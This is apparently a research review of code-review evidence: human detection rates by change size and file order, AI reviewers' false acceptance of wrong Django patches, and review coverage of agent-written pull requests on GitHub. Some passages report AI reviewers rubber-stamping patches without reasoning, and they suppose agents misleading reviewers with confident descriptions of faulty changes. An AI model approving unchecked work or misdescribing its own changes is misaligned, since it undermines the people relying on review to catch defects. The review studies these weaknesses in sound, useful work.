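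With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. It also provides little evidence about the advice to break up very large changes, because a change of 100 lines is already below every recommended limit and may not have overloaded the reviewers.

Di Biase and colleagues still recommend separating unrelated changes, because it took reviewers no more time and some of those given the combined version asked for it to be split. Their experiment split the change by purpose, so it doesn't show the effect of cutting a change every 200 lines. If the two halves of the column defect had ended up in separate pull requests, a reviewer would have had to connect code across two reviews to find it. Splitting a change to satisfy a size limit could therefore make delocalised defects harder to see.

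### File order

Most review tools list files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top, so a file's name can affect how fresh they are when they reach it.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on detection in *First Come First Served*. They wrote a change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each and put one defect in the first file and another in the last. For about half of their 106 participants, they renamed the files so that the two with defects swapped positions. They did not tell participants that the code contained defects.

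One of the faulty functions should have given a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but left out level 2. In the other file, a missing `break` statement made the program add the charge for unlisted countries to the British shipping charge.

| | Found when the file came first | Found when the file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount defect | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

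Only the result for the discount defect is statistically significant. The detection rate fell from 61% to 36%, a drop of about two fifths. Fregnan and colleagues report this as 64% lower odds of detection. That figure is larger because odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who missed it.

Position may have mattered less for the missing `break` because a reviewer can spot it from the pattern of the surrounding lines. To find the discount defect, a reviewer has to compare the code with its comment, a step that a hurried reader is more likely to skip. The experiment did not test this explanation, but participants did spend less time on the last file, which was on their screens for an average of 6.1 minutes, compared with 8.6 for the first. Even so, 73% said that the position of the discount defect had not influenced whether they found it.

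Fregnan and colleagues also found a similar pattern in real reviews. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, later files received fewer comments. This held even after they allowed for the number of lines changed and for test files, which attract fewer comments and often come late in alphabetical order.

It is less clear whether reviewers miss more defects in later files in practice. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects in *Does Order Matter?*. They labelled a file as buggy if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix that touched it. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in position 30 were buggy, but the overall relationship between position and bugginess was very weak.

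Even that small rise may have other causes. Only a pull request with at least 30 files has a file in position 30, so position is partly a measure of size. The label is also crude, because it depends on finding words such as "fix" in the descriptions of later changes, and a later fix may deal with a bug that was in the file before the review. More than half of the files count as buggy, which suggests that the label includes much more than defects missed in review.

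In the same study, each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds that any given file would receive a comment by 8.7%. The share of buggy files was above 60% in pull requests with two or three files, 35% in those with ten, and above 59% in those with more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context, but they warn against treating ten files as an ideal. The pattern could also reflect differences in what people use small and large pull requests for.

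Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Breaking the Alphabet*, surveyed 1,355 developers, most of them highly experienced. Only 10.2% considered alphabetical order the best arrangement, and almost 64% were concerned that it might cause them to miss bugs. Yet most of Fregnan's participants did not think position had affected them in the review they had just finished. People may recognise the problem more easily in general than in their own work.

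Baum and colleagues tested whether putting related code together helps reviewers find defects. They showed some of the large changes with related parts grouped and others with them scattered. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects an hour with the better orders and 7.0 with the worse ones, but individual results varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants to detect an effect, and they had 50. Grouping related code is a reasonable idea, but there is little evidence so far that it improves detection.

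### Checklists and risk scores

A checklist might reduce the load on memory by reminding reviewers what to look for. In a later experiment, 70 developers at a software outsourcing company in India reviewed Baum's three changes. Some worked unaided, some used an 18-item checklist, and others used a guided version that took them through the same items one class and method at a time. The researchers made sure at least one item was relevant to each defect, an advantage a checklist would not have in ordinary work.

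Participants found few defects with or without a checklist. The average detection rate was 12.5% for the small change, 7.5% for change A and 2.4% for change B. The plain checklist was associated with better results on change B. The guided version was associated with better results on the small change and worse results on change A, and it added about half an hour to the session. With so few defects found, however, a few lucky finds can produce differences like these, so the experiment gives no firm reason to adopt or reject either checklist.

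These scores were low compared with those of Baum's participants, who found 59% of the same defects on the small change. The gap is at least as large as any that change size or file order produced in these experiments. Most of the developers in India rarely reviewed code, and more than half had already worked over eight hours that day. They were also assigned to take part, whereas Baum's participants were mostly volunteers, the least successful of whom tended to drop out. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most, but a line limit that suits one group of reviewers may be far too high for another.

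Risk scores have better support. Yu, Cogo and colleagues, in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, built Gherald, a tool that estimates a change's risk using its author's experience with the project and how often the affected files and methods have needed bug fixes. It does not point to particular lines. The researchers asked 48 people to review three changes each, none longer than 200 lines, from a library of Java utilities. The defects were real mistakes that the library's developers had found and fixed later, not seeded ones, and one change in each set had no known defect.

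People who could see the risk scores found an average of 30% of the known defects, compared with 12% for those who could not. Half of the 26 people with the scores found at least one defect, as did five of the 22 without them. The difference is statistically significant, but Yu and colleagues classify the effect as small. They had aimed for 106 participants. Of the 90 who finished, they excluded 42 for reasons such as superficial reviewing or not understanding the code, so the result needs repeating with a larger group.

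The scores may have worked by prompting people to look harder. In a normal working day, extra attention to one change might leave less for the next, and an experiment with three changes can't show whether the total number of escaped defects would fall. Part of the score would also need rethinking for coding agents, though the history of the files would still be useful. Gherald rates authors as less risky if they have submitted many changes, so an agent that submits dozens a week could soon be rated like a long-time contributor.

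The 12% detection rate without the tool is far below what Baum's participants achieved, even though the changes were short. The reviewers were different people, and Yu and colleagues deliberately chose defects that had already slipped into the library, so these were probably harder to find than average. But such defects matter most for learning what review misses. Experiments that seed easier defects may overstate how well reviewers perform.

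### Applying the results to agent-written changes

The largest change in any of these experiments was Baum's change A, with 490 lines on screen, including some unchanged lines for context. Fregnan's change had fewer than 300 lines, and the others had at most 200. A 5,000-line pull request from a coding agent would be about ten times as long as the largest of these.

Experiments with 5,000-line changes would be hard to run. At 200 lines an hour, reading one carefully would take 25 hours, and Baum and colleagues lost many participants in a session that took those who finished about an hour and a half. Fregnan and colleagues limited their change to five files partly because they expected more people to abandon a longer review.

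Linear extrapolation from the existing figures also can't reliably predict detection rates for larger changes. A line from the small change (31 lines, 59% detection) to change A (490 lines, 35%) would reach zero at about 1,160 lines, implying that reviewers find nothing in longer changes. A line from change B (233 lines, 35%) to change A would be flat, implying that further length makes no difference. Both predictions are implausible, and the data can't show what happens between these two extremes.

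The experiments tested changes of up to a few hundred lines, so they give some guidance on agent-written pull requests of that size. Reviewers who set their own pace are likely to miss a larger share of the defects in them than in a change of 30 lines, especially if a defect depends on code in two distant files. The size of the increase is much less certain. People wrote the code in these experiments, and an agent may make different mistakes. Participants were also new to the code and could not question the author, which probably made their task harder than an ordinary review.

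In other ways their task was easier. Baum's participants found a defect about every six minutes in the large changes, so they had regular reminders that the code was faulty. Most of the Cisco reviews that Smart Bear sampled had no recorded defects. Someone reading 490 lines of mostly correct code may pay less attention than the participants did, and so miss a larger share of its defects.

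## Experiments on AI authorship and AI help in review

In the experiments on change size, file order and memory, people wrote the code and no AI system commented on it. Coding agents and AI reviewers change both conditions. Reviewers may read code differently if they believe an AI system wrote it, and an AI reviewer's comments may help or distract them. Some organisations want AI reviewers to work alone, so it also matters how often those reviewers approve faulty code or reject sound code.

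### Code labelled as AI-generated

Researchers can isolate the effect of AI authorship by showing everyone the same code and changing only what they say about its origin. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, did this with 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. Each participant reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers adapted the files from open-source code that people had written before October 2021, and added faults. They then labelled certain passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI, showing each label to some participants and not to others.

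Participants looked longer at the labelled passages. The difference was negligible for very simple code and grew with complexity. Participants spent about five seconds (33%) longer on a six-line passage with nested conditions and 15 seconds (60%) longer on a 25-line passage. The researchers measured thoroughness by how far the eye jumps between resting points, since short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label had no detectable effect on that distance, so participants spent longer on the labelled code but did not seem to read it in finer detail.

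The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and reading this prompt may explain some of the extra time better than AI authorship does. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt. Some treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, looking back and forth between the two. Others read it as documentation. A label that said only "AI-generated" might have had a smaller effect.

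In interviews, 20 participants said they had applied the same standards to all the code. The other 12 said they had looked for different problems in the labelled passages. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style and inconsistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. A company policy of taking "extra care" with AI code could therefore produce quite different reviews, depending on the reviewer.

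The extra time is also small. Fifteen extra seconds per 25 lines is ten minutes per thousand lines, although the eye tracker counted only the time when the eyes were resting on the code. In Paulk's data, better detection was associated with five extra hours per thousand lines.

### Opinions of the code and its author

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers' opinions in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*. In late 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four code snippets. The researchers randomly varied whether each snippet appeared to come from a junior or a very senior engineer, and whether the accompanying message said that the author had used AI. Participants rated the code's quality, readability and security, and the author's competence.

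Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on any of these ratings, but seniority did. Participants rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when a junior engineer had supposedly written it, and they thought less of the author. Seniority changed competence ratings about five times as much as disclosing AI use, whose effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers a Python snippet and told some of them that its author had AI assistance. Those engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

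The two results may be compatible. According to Butler and colleagues, the earlier experiment took place at a large Chinese technology company where 41% of participants had adopted AI, and the penalty came from those who had not. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to generate code at least occasionally. The penalty may fade as reviewers start using AI themselves. Many of the Microsoft engineers may also have overlooked the disclosure, which was part of a short message and not highlighted. Some noticed it, since 28 of 238 reviews with written feedback mentioned AI when the author had disclosed using it, compared with 7 of 236 when the author had not.

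Both experiments described a human author with an AI assistant. Reviewers might respond differently to a pull request that an agent wrote and submitted by itself, with nobody to hold responsible for it.

Beliefs about authorship can also change a decision that a reviewer has already made. For *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), Iannone, Camporese and colleagues asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes, both written by language models, for each of four real security flaws. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the fixes and let them choose again, with the code unchanged. Some participants tended to switch to the supposedly human fix, and a few admitted the bias, but most ignored the information.

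None of this shows whether reviewers catch more defects when they know AI was involved. Khojah's files and three of Butler's four snippets contained deliberate faults, but neither study reports a detection rate. Khojah and colleagues told participants that their performance would not be assessed. Butler and colleagues found that the labels did not affect the number of comments, but they did not count how many comments identified a defect. Some participants left no comments even on faulty snippets, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment. Both studies also used short pieces of code, which were unlikely to overload reviewers.

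### AI-written fixes at Meta

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at Meta that drafts patches to resolve human reviewers' comments. Before releasing it widely, Meta ran a randomised trial in its engineers' daily work, comparing reviews with and without these patches. Reviewers took over 5% longer when they could see the patches.

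The team investigated the slowdown and found that reviewers were stopping to check the AI patches. In a second trial, the team showed the patches to authors but collapsed them for reviewers, and the slowdown disappeared. After the full release, authors applied the tool's patch for about a fifth of the comments that called for a code change.

These trials have an advantage over laboratory experiments because the reviewers were doing their ordinary jobs on code that mattered to them. But the trials measured time, not defects. Although Meta treated the extra 5% of time as a harm, a reviewer who checks an AI patch may find a mistake in it. Collapsing the patch removes that check along with the delay. The tool also dealt only with problems that a person had already noticed, whereas an AI reviewer points out new ones.

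### Starting from an AI review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI comments help people find more problems. The researchers put a total of 48 issues into small Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, which 29 developers then reviewed. Most issues were maintainability defects, and between a fifth and a third were functional.

The developers worked under three conditions. In the first, they reviewed the program unaided. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they started from a review that identified every seeded issue and nothing else. The researchers had written this review themselves but presented it as automatic, to imitate a perfect tool. Each condition produced 24 reviews.

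| | Unaided | GPT-4 review supplied | Complete review supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that reviewers kept (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Seeded issues found (typical review) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on (all reviews) | 484 | 371 | 407 |
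| Review time in minutes (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more issues but found no more of the seeded ones. Two independent developers rated the extra issues GPT-4 had raised as less serious than the seeded ones, so the AI review added mostly minor points. Reviews took longer on average with either kind of help, although the differences were not statistically significant.

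GPT-4 missed some serious defects. For example, in a program that converts numbers, the option for hexadecimal (base 16) used base 8, so 255 would come out as 377 rather than FF. A developer who trusted the AI review to cover the logic would have had no reason to look there.

Tufano and colleagues conclude that the supplied comments anchored the reviewers, meaning that reviewers tended to stay close to the starting point they were given. Developers with an AI review mostly commented on the lines it had identified, whereas unaided developers spread their comments more widely and differed more from one another.

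GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the seeded issues on average. If the developers had then found half of the remaining 58%, as they did when working unaided, they would have ended up with roughly 71%. They ended up with 50%, so they added little to what the tool had found. Anchoring could explain this shortfall, though perhaps not all of it, because the issues that GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find.

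The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit or a serious harm. The estimated effect of the GPT-4 review on the odds of finding a seeded issue was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from about halving the odds to doubling them. The researchers also did not count how many of the comments developers kept were false alarms.

Existing comments can help reviewers as well as distract them. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code with or without seeing earlier reviewers' comments. The comments helped participants find specific types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. A comment about one missing check may remind a reviewer to look for others.

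GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current AI reviewer would supply a better starting point. Developers kept every comment in the complete review, so a better tool would probably raise the detection rate. But all of those comments were correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether developers would have rejected a wrong one, or what they would do if a tool that was usually right had missed something important. Newman and colleagues report that developers worry about relying too much on AI review.

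Tufano's team recommends that people review the code first and see the AI comments afterwards. Reviewers would still search the code independently, but they would not save time. The experiment did not test that order, and no one seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

### False acceptance and false alarm

When an AI reviewer works alone, its false acceptance rate is the share of faulty changes it approves, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct changes it rejects. Both rates are necessary because a reviewer could reduce either one to zero by simply rejecting or approving every change.

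Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured both on patches that look right but may be wrong. Coding agents wrote the patches to resolve real issues in Django, a widely used web framework, and every patch passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. The researchers identified the wrong ones with stricter tests.

Three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the issue and the whole codebase, run commands and write their own tests, but had no internet access. After the reviews, the researchers rechecked every label by hand with AI assistance, which left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

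| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| | High | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| | High | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
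| | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| | High | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

Higher effort settings reduced false acceptance in all three models. Opus, the largest, improved almost entirely between low and medium effort, Sonnet mostly between medium and high, and Haiku by similar amounts at each step. At low effort, Opus sometimes answered without any preliminary reasoning, and every time it did, it approved the patch. Six of those patches were wrong. This looks like rubber-stamping, and a team that lowered the effort setting to save money might not notice it.

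Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. The stricter tests reject about one in six of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests. At that rate, 167 of 1,000 such patches would be wrong, and Opus at high effort would accept about 76 of them. It would also reject about 48 of the 833 correct patches. The share of correct patches among those accepted would rise from 83% to 91%, leaving roughly one in eleven wrong.

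These figures may make the models look worse than they are, because the stricter tests come from the project's official fix and some check for behaviour that the original issue never mentioned. The researchers used an AI model to check this. It judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches and did not require it for 32, so some of the supposed false acceptances could be reasonable decisions. Without those 32 patches, the benefit of high effort over low is no longer statistically significant for any of the models. The false alarm rates are also imprecise. With only 35 correct patches, a measured rate of 6% is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%.

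The patches were difficult by design, because each had already passed a set of tests. An AI reviewer might therefore do better on a typical pull request. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that puts every change through AI review, but their conclusion that no setting is a strong safeguard does not favor that product.

### Finding known bugs in pull requests

A larger test scores AI reviewers on the usefulness of their comments instead of asking for a verdict. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, assembled 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with one bug that people had confirmed and fixed. A human reviewer had spotted the bug before the merge in half of them, while in the rest the bug was merged and somebody reported and fixed it later. The AI reviewers saw the change as it stood before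 the fix and were not told that it contained a known bug.

The best performer, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they had missed. Five months earlier, the best rate for Opus 4.6 was 47.7%. Each Opus 5 review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes, far less than a careful human reading of a 189-line change, the benchmark's median size.

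The success rate depends on how many comments a reviewer is willing to read. Opus 5 put the known bug first in 42% of cases, and counting up to ten comments raised its success rate to 77%. It wrote about six comments per review, and the benchmark compares them all with a single known bug. The comments that didn't match it may have been valuable, trivial or wrong. Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms, so their results don't show how much of a reviewer's time the comments would waste.

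The AI reviewers in the study opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and ran code in only 8% of them. They found bugs that were visible in the changed lines much more easily than bugs that depended on other files or on knowledge of the project. Human reviewers show the same weakness with delocalised defects, though limited working memory is presumably not the cause in AI reviewers.

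Explanations of the code also misled the models. In one case, all of them approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what it was supposed to do. Authors' notes in the Cisco study may have misled human reviewers in the same way. An agent that confidently describes its own faulty change could mislead both human and AI reviewers.

The AI reviewers' success rates were up to 25.5% lower on 800 further pull requests from two very large private codebases. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. A company that relies on the open-source results could therefore expect too much of an AI reviewer on its own code.

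### Adding people and AI reviewers together

Yang and colleagues also estimate that human reviewers alone catch 50% of the bugs, and that human reviewers and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1%. The researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and bugs that had escaped, so the 50% reflects their selection and doesn't measure human ability. It also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

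The combined figure follows from the same choice. People had caught all the bugs in one half of the benchmark, and Opus 5 found 64.2% of those in the other half:

50% + (50% × 64.2%) = 82.1%

The 82.1% estimate assumes that people would have found the same bugs if they had read the AI comments first. Tufano's experiment gives a reason to doubt this. If reviewers focus on the AI comments, they may overlook some bugs they would have caught unaided, and the combined result would be lower. The estimate is more plausible if people finish their own review before they see the tool's.

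AI reviewers could still help considerably, because they found many bugs that people had missed. In Yang's statistical comparison, people were relatively better at catching maintainability problems and AI reviewers at catching severe bugs. A team might therefore have people concentrate on design and maintenance while an AI reviewer searches for failures, but the study did not test this division of work.

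### How test sets differ from real review

Some tests of AI reviewers use short programming exercises, which are very different from pull requests. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) audits review tests built from three collections of such exercises, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each test item pairs a stated requirement with a correct program and a faulty one. In a real pull request, the reviewer often has to work out the requirement from a brief description, and the fault may depend on files that the author did not change.

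AI reviewers can become much less reliable when the code does not state its requirements. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook mistakes planted in small functions, such as a wrong rule for leap years. When the mistakes depended on specialist knowledge that the code did not state, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. In one function, which estimated a rate between known values, all five AI reviews objected to an assumption about sorting, missed the incorrect estimation method and declared the implementation correct. Each experiment used only five functions, so the exact rates mean little, but the result illustrates why an AI reviewer that scores well on self-contained exercises may still miss violations of a company's own rules.

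Other tests treat human reviewers' comments as the right answers. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT reproduced only 10% of the improvements that people had suggested on 179 pull requests, but about 40% of the additional issues it raised pointed to meaningful problems. Such a test would have given ChatGPT a low score and counted all of those meaningful findings as errors. It would also reward an AI reviewer for repeating a human's pointless comment.

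In *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar problems across 104 research papers from 2015 to 2025. Few of the tests ran the code to check whether a review was right, and many used poor measures of review quality. The researchers also found little coverage of broader tasks that become more important as changes grow, such as working out which other parts of a system a change will affect or splitting a mixed change into coherent pieces.

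Public code creates a further problem, because a model may have seen the official fix during training. Shen and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write the official Django fixes from the issue descriptions alone. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines that did not appear in the description, and every such line for 38 of the 67 issues. Remembering the fix did not seem to help it judge other solutions. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches in reviews that drew heavily on this memory and 46% in the rest, although the patches in the first group may have been harder. A model has no such memory of private code, so its errors there may follow a different pattern.

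### Agent-written changes of a thousand lines or more

No published experiment appears to have measured how many defects people find in agent-written changes of a thousand lines or more. The longest program in Tufano's experiment had 528 lines, slightly more than the largest change in Baum's, and GPT-4 commented on that program but did not write it. Shen's patches came from coding agents, but only AI models reviewed them.

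In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, AI reviewers were less likely to find the known bug in larger changes, even after the researchers controlled for the type of change, the severity of the bug and whether the bug was visible in the changed lines. An increase of one standard deviation in size, on a logarithmic scale, was associated with a 41% drop in the odds of finding the bug. Bugs were also harder to find in changes that mixed several kinds of file, such as source code, tests and configuration. AI reviewers can therefore miss more in large changes even without the time pressure that human reviewers face.

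Part of that drop may come from how the benchmark is scored. A large change probably contains more defects than a small one, but the benchmark counts only one known bug per change. If an AI reviewer's top five comments all describe other real bugs, the known bug still counts as missed. Seeding defects in large agent-written changes would reduce this problem and let researchers compare people and AI reviewers on the same code.

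## Repository studies of agent-written pull requests

GitHub keeps a public record of how developers handle agents' work in real projects. Researchers use it to compare agent-written and human-written pull requests on size, comments, time to merge and outcome. They can't use it to calculate the share of defects that reviewers catch. They also have to infer who wrote each change and comment, and wrong inferences can distort the results.

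### Identifying agents' work

Much of this research uses *AIDev*, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents, collected up to 1 August 2025. They come from 116,211 GitHub repositories, which store each project's code and history. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced the dataset and identified the pull requests by traces that each agent leaves, most often a prefix in the name of the branch (the separate line of work where a change is prepared).

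| Agent | Identifying trace | Pull requests in popular repositories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Branch name starts with "codex/" | 21,799 |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name starts with "copilot/", plus the account name | 4,970 |
| Devin | Devin's own bot account | 4,827 |
| Cursor | Branch name starts with "cursor/" | 1,541 |
| Claude Code | "Co-Authored-By: Claude" in the text | 459 |

The counts come from *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) and cover pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 in repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). Codex wrote 65% of these pull requests, although its data begin only in mid-May 2025. Averages across agents in this dataset therefore mostly reflect Codex's first 11 weeks, and today's agents are much more capable.

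The star threshold matters because only 3.6% of AIDev's pull requests come from these popular repositories. Many of the other repositories are probably hobby projects with a single developer and nobody else to review the code.

Some agent-written pull requests also look like human work. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, notes that Copilot and Devin submit pull requests from bot accounts, while those from Codex, Claude Code and usually Cursor appear under the developer's own account. If the developer also renames the branch or deletes the agent's signature, a search will miss the agent's involvement. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, searched AIDev's comparison sample of human pull requests for signs of automation, checked the matches by hand, and removed 1,044 pull requests, about a sixth of the sample. Studies that don't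 filter their human samples this way will tend to understate the differences between agents and people.

### The size of agent-written changes

In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) sorted 6,727 of the agent-written pull requests in these data by size. Half changed fewer than about 124 lines, and a quarter changed more than 324. Most were therefore within the popular limit of 200 to 400 lines, but the median was about five times the 24 lines that Google reported before coding agents existed.

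However, Google's changes are a poor baseline for open-source projects. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) made a closer comparison within 489 popular Python repositories, using data up to November 2025. They divided each project's period of agent use into four parts and randomly drew equal numbers of merged agent and human pull requests from each part, for a total of 2,275 of each. The samples match by project and period but not by task.

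Agents and people changed similar numbers of lines overall. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen agent pull request exceeds a randomly chosen human one on each measure, where 50% means no difference. These probabilities are calculated from the published effect sizes, with ties split evenly.

| Agent | More lines changed | More comments | Longer time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 64% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
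| Devin | 63% | 68% | 46% |
| Cursor | No clear difference | 62% | No clear difference |
| OpenAI Codex | 45% | 43% | 40% |
| GitHub Copilot | 41% | 64% | 40% |
| All five | No clear difference | 57% | 43% |

Claude Code and Devin tended to make larger changes than people did, and Copilot smaller ones. The average for all five agents doesn't show these differences, and it would change if developers switched agents. Agents' changes merged slightly faster than people's, perhaps because developers often used agents for routine work, most commonly documentation.

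A sample of merged changes leaves out those that reviewers rejected, which may have been larger. This omission matters most for Devin, whose pull requests had an estimated 43% chance of merging. The estimate for Claude Code was 84%, close to the human rate of about 85%.

### More code after adopting Cursor

Agents can overload reviewers by helping developers write more changes, even if individual changes are no larger. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) estimated how much adopting Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, increased projects' code output. They identified 806 repositories from Cursor configuration files, which also gave approximate adoption dates between January 2024 and March 2025. They compared the change in each project's output with the change in 1,380 similar repositories that had not visibly adopted Cursor.

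In the first month, adopters added 281% more lines than expected from the comparison. A project that would otherwise have added 1,000 lines that month would have added about 3,800. Reading them at 200 lines an hour would take 19 hours instead of five. The gain had faded after two months.

Warnings from a code scanner rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both increases lasted. Much of this came from having more code. In a model that adjusted for codebase size, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings and raised complexity by 9%. He and colleagues argue that the added complexity then slowed development, which could explain why the gain in output faded. But the configuration files don't show how much developers used Cursor after the first month, so some may simply have lost interest.

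The study also measured lines added to a project rather than lines awaiting review. The median project had three contributors and 18 pull requests in total, so a large part of the new code may never have been reviewed.

### Where the 61% figure comes from

Duma and colleagues report that 20,621 of the 33,596 agent-written pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories (61%) had no recorded review activity. The figure does not separate merged pull requests from rejected ones, so it isn't the share of agent-written code that entered projects without review.

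The results also depend on what counts as a review. AIDev stores 39,122 discussion comments separately from 28,875 verdicts, such as approvals, and 19,450 comments on specific lines of code. Duma and colleagues analysed exactly 39,122 comments, so they appear to have counted only discussion comments. They acknowledge that their method treats an approval without comments as no review, however carefully the reviewer read the code.

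The measured review rate depends even more on which projects are sampled. In repositories that also had human pull requests in the sample, 29% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of human ones. In the other repositories, 74% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review. A project's habits therefore seem to matter more than whether an agent wrote the code, although Duma and colleagues did not control for the size or difficulty of the changes.

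*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) used a better measure, the share of pull requests with at least one formal review by a person other than the author. In open-source AI research repositories, this share was about 80% for pull requests without signs of AI use and typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests a few prolific contributors caused it. Among the heavily automated contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate was below 30%.

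*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that review coverage was lower for agent-written pull requests than for human-written ones. The gap may be closing, since coverage of agent-written pull requests improved over time while coverage of human-written ones stayed stable.

### Bot comments and human scrutiny

Comment counts can make agent-written changes look better reviewed than they are. The table uses Duma and colleagues' totals for repositories with both kinds of pull request.

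| Average comments per pull request | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| From AI systems | 1.74 | 1.00 |
| From people, giving commands to agents or other tools | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| From people, all other comments | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Total | 2.40 | 1.79 |

Agent-written pull requests had about a third more comments in total, but about 40% fewer ordinary comments from people. Comments from AI systems may also explain the higher counts for agents in Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' study, since its measure does not separate them from people's comments.

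The categories are crude. "Ordinary" comments include "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"), which reviewers may write whether or not they have read the code carefully. A person who tells an agent to fix a missing check has found a defect, but the researchers' classification would probably treat the comment as a command. Some of the apparent loss of human review may therefore just be reviewers addressing an agent instead of a colleague.

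Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell by roughly half from early 2024, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. This suggests that reviewers pay less attention to each line, but the figure would also fall if the new code had fewer problems, as would found-defect density in the Cisco study.

### Instant merges and long exchanges

Dao and colleagues found that 28.3% of agent-written pull requests were merged within a minute of opening. These pull requests changed a median of 68 lines. Reading that many lines would take about 20 minutes at 200 lines an hour, so nobody could have carefully reviewed a change of that size after it opened.

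Developers merged 43% of Codex's pull requests within a minute, compared with 3% for Claude Code, 1% for Devin and 0.1% for Copilot. By these figures, Codex accounts for about 98% of these merges. Codex's pull requests appear under the developer's own account, so the developer may have read the code before opening the pull request and then merged it at once. GitHub's record doesn't show whether the developer did this or merged the code without reviewing it properly, and in either case there may have been no other reviewer.

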